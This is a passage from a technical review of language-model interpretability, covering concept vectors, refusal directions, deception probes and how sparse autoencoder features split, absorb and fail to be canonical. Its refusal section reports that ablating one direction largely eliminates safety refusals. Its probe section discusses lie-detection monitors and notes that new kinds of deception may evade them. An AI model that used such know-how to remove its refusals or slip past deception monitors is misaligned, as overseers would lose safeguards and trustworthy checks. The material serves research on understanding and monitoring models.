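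These tests often disagree. Ying and colleagues found that one general truth direction classified statements with at least 85 per cent accuracy in every domain. But steering Llama 3.1 8B with a general direction reduced its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while most of the specific directions increased it. The effects were small, averaging −0.07 and +0.05 in log-probability, and factual questions suit directions computed from factual statements. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) had already warned that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that makes a model's text more truthful. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports different results for detecting deception and controlling it.

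A vector's average effect across many prompts may also differ from its effect on a single prompt. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Showing that a vector generally increases refusals doesn't establish that it would have made the model refuse that particular prompt.

### Refusal and the limits of one direction

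Explaining refusal with a single direction was a prominent success. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that reduced refusals of harmful requests when removed and caused refusals of harmless ones when added. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether that direction also covered other reasons for not complying, such as missing information or missing abilities. They computed a difference-of-averages vector for each of 11 sets of prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

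Steering with any of the 11 vectors had almost the same effect on how often models refused, including on harmless requests. The vectors differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. An analyst who relied on steering alone might conclude that refusal is one thing.

Ablation gave a different picture. The safety vector's removal largely eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the time on the sets involving missing information, missing abilities and similar problems. The geometry makes this unsurprising. Ablating a unit vector r replaces an activation x with

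x − (x · r)r.

If another refusal vector has a cosine of 0.5 with r, projecting out r leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87 per cent, of that vector's length. Steering along r, by contrast, also pushes the activation along the other vector at half strength.

But one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly, so the narrow choice of examples was part of the problem, along with the limit to a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence that refusal has several dimensions. It searched for sets of perpendicular directions that control refusal both individually and in any positive combination, and found sets of up to five in all the models tested. Other features, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, may inherently need more than one dimension.

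### The case for naming the concept first

Defenders of concept vectors can point out that analysts found most of these failures because the concept had a name. An analyst who claims that a vector represents truth can test it on negated statements, sycophantic answers or a model told to lie, and see it fail. When an algorithm finds a direction, analysts have to work out what it is supposed to mean before they can test it this way.

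TCAV has also done well in a test with a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on them. TCAV closely tracked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. People who looked at saliency maps of the same networks identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

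Simple vectors are often good detectors too. According to Jayabahu, probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained on honest and deceptive instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception, which was absent from their training data. Moustafa and colleagues found that more complicated probes only occasionally outperformed logistic regression, and that switching to SAE latents brought no clear improvement.

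Probes can also find lies that don't show in the text. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and deceptive responses. A language model reading the transcripts was the best detector overall. It couldn't detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because whether a denial is false depends on what the model being tested has learned, but a probe trained on the benchmark itself could.

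For a monitor, it may not matter much whether the model uses the information that can be decoded from it. A direction that reliably accompanies lying is useful even if the model's later layers don't use it. But the monitor does need labelled examples of the kinds of lie it will be used to detect. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as varied as possible, but they warn that new types of deception may still evade the probe.

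## What sparse autoencoder latents assume about features

Concept vectors need labelled examples, so an analyst can't compute one for a kind of lie that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need them. It learns its own dictionary of directions, and people work out afterwards what the entries (latents) respond to. But even before training starts, the SAE's design limits what a latent can be, so the latents don't come only from the model being studied.

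### One activation, step by step

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, which is usually much longer than x. The decoder uses z to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts the numbers in W, D, b and c. Each column of D is one latent's direction and has length 1. The function g, such as ReLU, sets most latent values to zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard loss, which training tries to minimise:

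‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an SAE has learned one latent for each of the five directions in the pentagon example. The activation (0.31, 0.95) lies exactly along direction 2. Its dot products with the five directions are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. If the encoder multiplies each by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45, ReLU leaves 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns direction 2 at full strength, which is the original activation. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. If latent 2 were 0.95 instead of 1, the loss would be 0.0975, so the penalty makes latent values slightly lower than the true strengths.

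As before, features 2 and 5 together produce the same activation as feature 1 at strength 0.62. The correct breakdown has two latents at 1, for a penalty of 0.2. Latent 1 alone rebuilds the activation just as well with a penalty of 0.062, so the loss is lower for the wrong breakdown. The encoder above does activate only latent 1 (at 0.45). If a model has many features active at once, an SAE can still explain the activation with a few latents, but they may be the wrong ones.

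### How a latent gets its label

Training gives a latent a direction but no label. *DECODE* (2026) describes labelling as a separate step, usually done by a language model, and warns that these models are prone to writing unfaithful explanations. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a language model infers what a latent responds to from ten texts that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ten that don't. The model is also instructed to look at the words before the marked tokens, because a latent can respond to something earlier in the text.

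As with neurons, researchers often score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes a score that checks only whether the latent is active on a new text, not how strongly. If the strength carries information, such as how far along a scale something lies, a label can omit that information and still score perfectly.

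### Directions that add up

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write out the account of activations behind SAEs:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of a feature and fᵢ is its strength, which can't be negative. A feature is thus a direction, its contribution doesn't depend on which other features are present, and only a few are present at once. Matching latents to features one for one also assumes that there are about as many features as latents.

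If features simply add up, describing an object in more detail should activate extra latents and leave the original ones active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues first confirmed that wide enough SAEs behave this way on artificial activations built from known directions. They then put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns and recorded which latents were active at the noun in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel."

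Adding adjectives switched off latents that the noun alone had activated. Bolik and colleagues conclude that, outside idealised settings, latents don't combine as a simple collection of independent features. But some of the change may come from the language model rather than the SAE. With the adjectives added, the word before "shovel" is "yellow" instead of "a", so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off. Still, the result is evidence against reading a list of active latents as a list of the shovel's properties.

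A TopK SAE could not have passed this test because it keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input. A new latent can switch on only if another switches off.

### What the encoder can separate

SAEs that share the same account of features can still find different features, because they differ in the function g. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the region of activation space where a latent can be active for each common choice of g. A latent can match a single concept only if this region contains that concept's activations and no others.

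| Encoder | What it does to the latent values | Where a latent can be active | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replaces negative values with zero | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Keeps a value only if it exceeds the latent's own threshold | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
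| TopK | Keeps the K largest values | In a set of pyramid-shaped wedges | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

Suppose three concepts lie along the same line, at 1, 2 and 3. A single flat boundary can separate the concept at 1 or the one at 3 from the others, but not the one at 2. For instance, a ReLU latent that activates above 1.5 responds to both 2 and 3. Angle can't separate the concepts either, because all three lie in the same direction from the origin.

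Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose encoder measures distances. Each latent i has a prototype wᵢ, a learned point among the activations, and the latent values are

z = sparsemax(−s‖x − wᵢ‖²),

where s is a scaling factor. Sparsemax finds the closest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and this list often contains zeros. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and s = 1, an activation at 2 gives the values 0, 1 and 0, so the middle concept has its own latent. An activation at 1.5 gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

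They trained all four types of SAE on artificial data in which clusters of points stood for concepts. They measured how well a latent matched a concept with the F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on every example of the concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but never more than 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. TopK did fairly poorly on both. SpaDE scored 1 on both, although it seems to have split a third cluster in two.

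Another test used five clusters, with between 6 and 126 dimensions each, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other three used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

The researchers built these datasets to break particular assumptions, so the failures mainly confirm the mathematics. The results on trained networks are more informative. In small language models trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the cleanest latents for all ten photo categories, with perfect scores for a few, such as "French horn" and "gas pump". It also recovered foreground and background, and object parts such as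 hands, fish fins and dogs' ears.

SpaDE's advantage may not carry over to other data. Its latent values sum to 1, which suits concepts that exclude one another, as parts of speech and these image categories do. An activation from the middle of a conversation probably carries many features that can occur together. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they present SpaDE as an example of fitting an SAE to its data, not as the best design. Fitting an SAE this way requires knowing how concepts are arranged in the model, which is much of what researchers want to learn from an SAE.

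### Days of the week on a circle

Each latent in all of these SAEs has a single direction, but some features may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature can be broken down into simpler ones. It can be if it is a sum of two statistically independent parts, as a location might be if its latitude and longitude were independent, or a mixture of parts that never occur together, as dog breeds would be if each had its own direction.

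They found candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay around a circle in the right order. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

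A circle has two dimensions, yet an SAE will tend to use many latents for it. Take a circle of radius 1 and k evenly spaced directions, and allow only one latent to be active at a time. The hardest points to rebuild lie halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/k from each. The best an SAE can do there is to set one latent to cos(π/k), which leaves an error of

sin(π/k).

| Latents (k) | Worst error with one latent active | Total latent activity at the same point for a perfect fit with two |
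|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

An analyst needs 32 latents to represent the circle with an error of at most 0.1, and 315 for an error of at most 0.01. The circle is the same in both cases, so the number of latents reflects the error the analyst accepts, not the number of features in the model.

If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point exactly. With k evenly spaced latents, the two values at a point halfway between neighbouring directions sum to 1/cos(π/k), which is 2 for three latents and close to 1 for 64. The loss penalises this sum, so adding latents still lowers the loss even when the fit is already perfect.

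Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this happen when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into progressively smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. The researchers worry that an SAE could use up its latents on a few common curves and miss rarer features. In one simulation with a single such curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape early. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case real models resemble.

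### Whether the gaps between days mean anything

The calculation for the whole circle matters only if the model uses the points between the days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The same movement close to the output had a smoother effect, which may explain why earlier studies found a continuous ring.

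They also looked for something the gaps might represent. Time of day was a plausible candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that early and late times shift a day's activation towards its neighbours. In Llama, Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by more than an hour. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle, not around it.

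If the model uses only the seven days, seven latents can represent them with no error, although the worst error over the full circle would be 0.43. Days of the week, the best-known example of a curved feature, may therefore suit an SAE quite well. Their order, such as Monday lying between Sunday and Tuesday, can be read from the angles between the latents' directions but not from a list of active latents.

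The evidence that the model represents days discretely is incomplete. Part of the step pattern in the early-layer experiment came from the scores the model gives to the day names, which are discrete anyway. Features such as colour or temperature may be more continuous, and Gupta and colleagues left those for later work.

### Curves spread over many latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (April 2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how SAEs handle curved sets of activations in general. They distinguish three outcomes:

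- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole curve, and their values change smoothly along it.
- **Shattering:** different latents are active on different stretches, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

To see when capture, shattering and dilution occur, they mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, into artificial activations and trained TopK SAEs on them. Capture worked best with about four active latents. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution. An analyst could therefore get any of the three outcomes from the same shapes by changing K, the number of active latents.

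They then trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Even these SAEs needed, on average, far more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions, which matches dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. For weekdays, individual latents responded mainly to particular days, but the regions in which they were active depended on the type of SAE. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle and the standard SAE used flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts.

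Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, to try to reassemble features split across them. This recovered known sets, such as colours and temperatures, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the known sets. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

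### The case for many small latents

SAE latents can still be useful for studying a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) showed this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line.

The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. The learned dictionary had ten latents for the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three were usually active at once. Activations rebuilt from these ten latents alone closely matched all 150 averages, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. When the researchers replaced the count with a different one inside the six dimensions, this changed whether the model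 broke the line. These results are good evidence that the curve matters to the behaviour and that the latents approximate it well.

The latents also helped the researchers find the curve. They had first tried to study the task without a dictionary and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The drawback comes later, when the explanation has to describe many latents and their interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call "a kind of complexity tax on the interpretation". The geometric explanation is that some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, which signals that the edge is near. This is much simpler than listing which pairs of count and width latents influence which other latents.

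Gurnee and colleagues could find the simpler description because they could label every activation with its exact count. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and becomes difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to measure. Deception is presumably one such concept, so an analyst studying it might have to work with the fragments.

### Word order and products

Even a perfect account of individual concepts leaves out how they relate to each other. If a model represented a sentence by adding one direction for each word, "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" would produce the same activation.

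In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (August 2026) tested a different account, in which the model combines each item (the filler) with its position (the role) by multiplication. If fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role, the sentence becomes

f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …,

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the products are:

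| Sentence | Cats as subject | Cats as object | Dogs as subject | Dogs as object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A plain sum of the two words gives (1, 1) for both sentences, while the products differ between them. In a real model, a linear transformation mixes these numbers, so the pattern isn't visible in any one of them.

McCoy and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the input, at every layer, with the formulas' output. Accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points. They could also edit one part of the structure. For instance, when they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject, the model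 responded as if the word had moved. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

Plain sums could still describe the model if it had a separate feature for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "dogs as object", and an SAE could have a latent for each. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formulas. If every pair had its own unrelated direction, the formulas couldn't predict the missing ones, and putting n leftover words in order would be a guess with a 1/n! chance of being right. The formulas did much better than that for nearly all the models and tasks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. So the models seem to build at least some pairs from reusable parts. However, the inputs followed fairly rigid templates and the researchers specified the possible roles, so it isn't clear how far this extends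 to ordinary text.

SAEs can succeed even if a model uses role-and-filler structure, because each product of a filler and a role, written out as a list of numbers, is itself a direction. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used this fact to construct SAEs directly from fitted role-and-filler formulas, and these performed about as well as SAEs trained in the usual way. Their test sentences used 77 occupations, each of which could be the subject or the object, and five verbs, so 159 latents would cover every pair. Ordinary language has far more words and positions, so a dictionary with a latent for every pair would be enormous, and nothing in it would show that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" involve the same animal.

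Another option is to put the multiplication into the SAE. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes PolySAE, which adds products of latents because a plain sum can't distinguish a compound concept from its parts merely occurring together.

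## Feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Ordinary SAEs learn many compound latents, even without multiplication in their design, because the sparsity penalty favors them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a large enough SAE will find the single correct list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, connect that hope to safety because researchers with a full list might be able to check that a model never lies.

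Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list of units canonical if it has three properties:

- **Unique:** there is only one such list, so separate training runs should find the same units.
- **Complete:** the list includes every feature that the model has.
- **Atomic:** no unit on the list breaks down into simpler ones.

### Blue squares

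Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, an SAE can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). Reconstructing it requires a value of 1 on each of the two separate latents, or a value of √2 on a single "blue square" latent with direction (1/√2, 1/√2).

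| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a blue square | Total latent activity | Has a "blue" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | No |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the one with combinations has a lower sparsity penalty and therefore a lower loss. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using one latent instead of two lets another latent be active. Either way, training favours a latent for "blue square" and leaves none for "blue" alone. Leask and colleagues call this composition.

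Combined latents become more common as the dictionary grows because representing every combination takes more latents. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones. A dictionary can also mix the two kinds. For three colours and three shapes, it might have six basic latents and a seventh for "blue square". The "blue" latent would then be active on blue circles and blue triangles but not on blue squares.

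In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. For example, a latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that each narrow latent's direction then includes the general punctuation direction, because a comma is always a punctuation mark. No latent then represents punctuation in general, even though the model may well use that category.

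### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, to find out what larger dictionaries add. They also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined output counts it twice.

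For instance, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 has nothing similar. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differed by about half as much, at 2.52 on those inputs and 2.23 elsewhere.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by direction. For GPT-2, they counted a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. The count depends on the cutoff, which they chose after looking at the data. For Gemma, they set it at 0.4.

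They could then turn one SAE into the next larger one, going from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps. At each step they added the novel latents one by one, then replaced groups of old latents with the reconstruction latents that resembled them. Both changes improved the reconstruction on average. Adding novel latents raised the number active on each input. The swaps usually lowered it, so the larger SAE represented much of the same information with fewer active latents.

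This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Stitching can't show that any SAE is complete, though, because the test always needs a larger one for comparison.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were compounds. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of the 2,304 simpler directions in its own dictionary.

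The "Einstein" latent broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each part with its nearest match from such an SAE made reconstruction only slightly worse.

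They also tested whether a latent could be identified from descriptions of its parts. GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of one latent's parts and tried to pick that latent's description from five options, the other four chosen at random. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because the wrong options could be about anything. Each part's description was also based on descriptions of the latents that used it, and these could include the right answer.

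The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so many latents do share simpler parts. But nearly half the variance is unexplained, and some of it may be specific to Einstein. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts the decomposition but notes that "Einstein" may still deserve its own dictionary entry. Someone also has to choose a meta-SAE's dictionary size, so its parts needn't be atomic either.

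Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, such as those Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and their methods don't identify such units or the right dictionary size for a task. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best.

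### A latent for L that misses "lion"

Absorption is worse for an analyst than splitting. Latents produced by splitting can still have accurate labels, whereas absorption leaves a general latent that looks reliable but doesn't activate on some of the inputs its label covers. For example, an SAE might have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", the model's activation contains the L direction and a direction specific to lions. If each latent represents only its own direction, both must be active, and the sparsity penalty is 2 by the same arithmetic as before. If the "lion" latent's direction includes the L direction, that latent can represent both by itself, with a penalty of 1.41. The L latent must then be inactive on "lion", or the reconstruction would include L twice.

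This doesn't require a bigger dictionary. There are two latents either way, and only the direction of the "lion" latent changes.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, extend the calculation to partial absorption. Let z be the strength of the general feature, r the strength of the specific remainder, and a the share of the general feature that moves into the specific latent. The total activity is

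(1 − a)z + √((az)² + r²).

With z and r both 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2 when a = 0 to 1.62 when a = 0.5 and 1.41 when a = 1. They prove that any absorption lowers the L1 penalty if the reconstruction stays the same. A TopK SAE gains only from full absorption, which frees one of the k slots for another latent.

### The "starts with S" test

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first produced it in artificial data with four known features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stayed inactive exactly when both were present, and the specific feature's latent took on a direction that was the sum of the two features' directions.

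They then looked at spelling in Gemma 2 2B, where the right answer is easy to check. In a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which instead activated a latent for variants of that word. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

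The model still used this information. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, gives the example of a latent for tokens starting with S that is active on 95 per cent of them and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. Chanin and colleagues' measure probably underestimates the problem. It counts a case only when the general latent is inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over, and it doesn't work beyond layer 17, because the spelling information has moved to a later token.

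They also saw ordinary splitting, with one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because an analyst can easily find both latents.

### Changing the training objective

The most successful remedy so far is the Matryoshka SAE from Bussmann and colleagues. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation using all the latents, and also using only the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. If a general latent among the first 2,048 didn't activate on "lion", the smallest reconstruction would get worse, because it can't use a "lion" latent from later in the dictionary.

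They compared it with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that spreads its limit on active latents over a batch of inputs. Both SAEs read the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and had about 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50 per cent longer. The improvement also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. In ordinary SAEs, a latent for female words covered "Lily" and "Sue" when the dictionary had 300 latents but missed them when it had 1,000. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general latent for female names that still covered them.

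But nesting doesn't produce a canonical list of latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), nested SAEs also don't identify which general latent each specific latent belongs to. Researchers still choose the number and size of the levels.

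Jin and colleagues add a penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing one feature between them. They prove that the penalty works against absorption under a condition that held for 88 per cent of the absorption cases they checked. They also report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality.

Levinson tries to reduce composition by training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalising latents that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation between when different latents were active fell by 7.5 per cent. An automated interpretability score rose only slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6 per cent of latents scored better than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. One latent for the word "too" split into two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too", so penalising compound latents can also cause splitting,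 although this split was probably an improvement.

Absorption also doesn't account for all the latents that stop activating. In the "yellow shovel" experiment, nouns typically lost between 20 and 60 per cent of their latents. Bolik and colleagues saw the same trend in Matryoshka SAEs, where nouns should have lost far fewer latents if absorption were the main cause.

### Changing only the random seed

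Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which are generated from a number called the seed. If an SAE finds a unique list of features, changing the seed shouldn't change the list. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs with different seeds on the same activations in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

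In Pythia 160M, a small research model, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42 per cent of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

Latents without a match had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted the latent's activity well. The latent paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so an analyst with only that SAE would have had no latent for this pattern.

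ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the incomplete overlap, because allowing more active latents reduces absorption but also lowered the overlap.

There could still be a single true list of features if each SAE has room for only part of it. Small dictionaries would mostly contain the same common features, and larger ones would add different selections from a huge number of rare features. This could explain why overlap falls as dictionaries grow, but overlap should rise again once they are large enough to hold nearly all the features, and nobody has shown that it does. Until someone does, one SAE's list is at best a sample that depends partly on chance.

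### The latents that are most active

Unreliable latents would matter less if they were rarely active, but the most heavily used latents had the worse scores in Zhang and Wang's October 2026 study. The researchers define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of all latent activity,

|fᵢ| / (|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

and average this over many inputs. Activity is quite concentrated. In a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten that are active most often account for 7.8 per cent of all activity, and in some SAEs for over 30 per cent.

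To score a latent, Zhang and Wang gave a language model its description and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The model succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the others. The gap was small on average but about five points for TopK SAEs. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, showed no significant gap. They suggest that this may be because those SAEs had many active latents per input.

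Dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent, counting latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Some of these pairs do the same thing in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent was active on "the" 316 times and another was active on possessives such as "whose" 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet when the researchers added either latent's direction where neither was active, the model's score for the same target word rose by a similar amount. An explanation based on only one of these latents would suggest that the effect depends on that latent's context, when the context makes little difference.

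Dominance measures a latent's activity, not its influence on the output, so a dominant latent isn't necessarily important. But analysts will see dominant latents most often.

### Real structure or an effect of the penalty

On one view of splitting, models represent things at several levels of detail, such as punctuation in general and commas in particular, and dictionaries of different sizes capture different levels. If so, the narrow latents should match distinctions that later layers use, and the same ones should appear in separate training runs. An SAE trained to keep general latents should also be able to keep the narrow ones.

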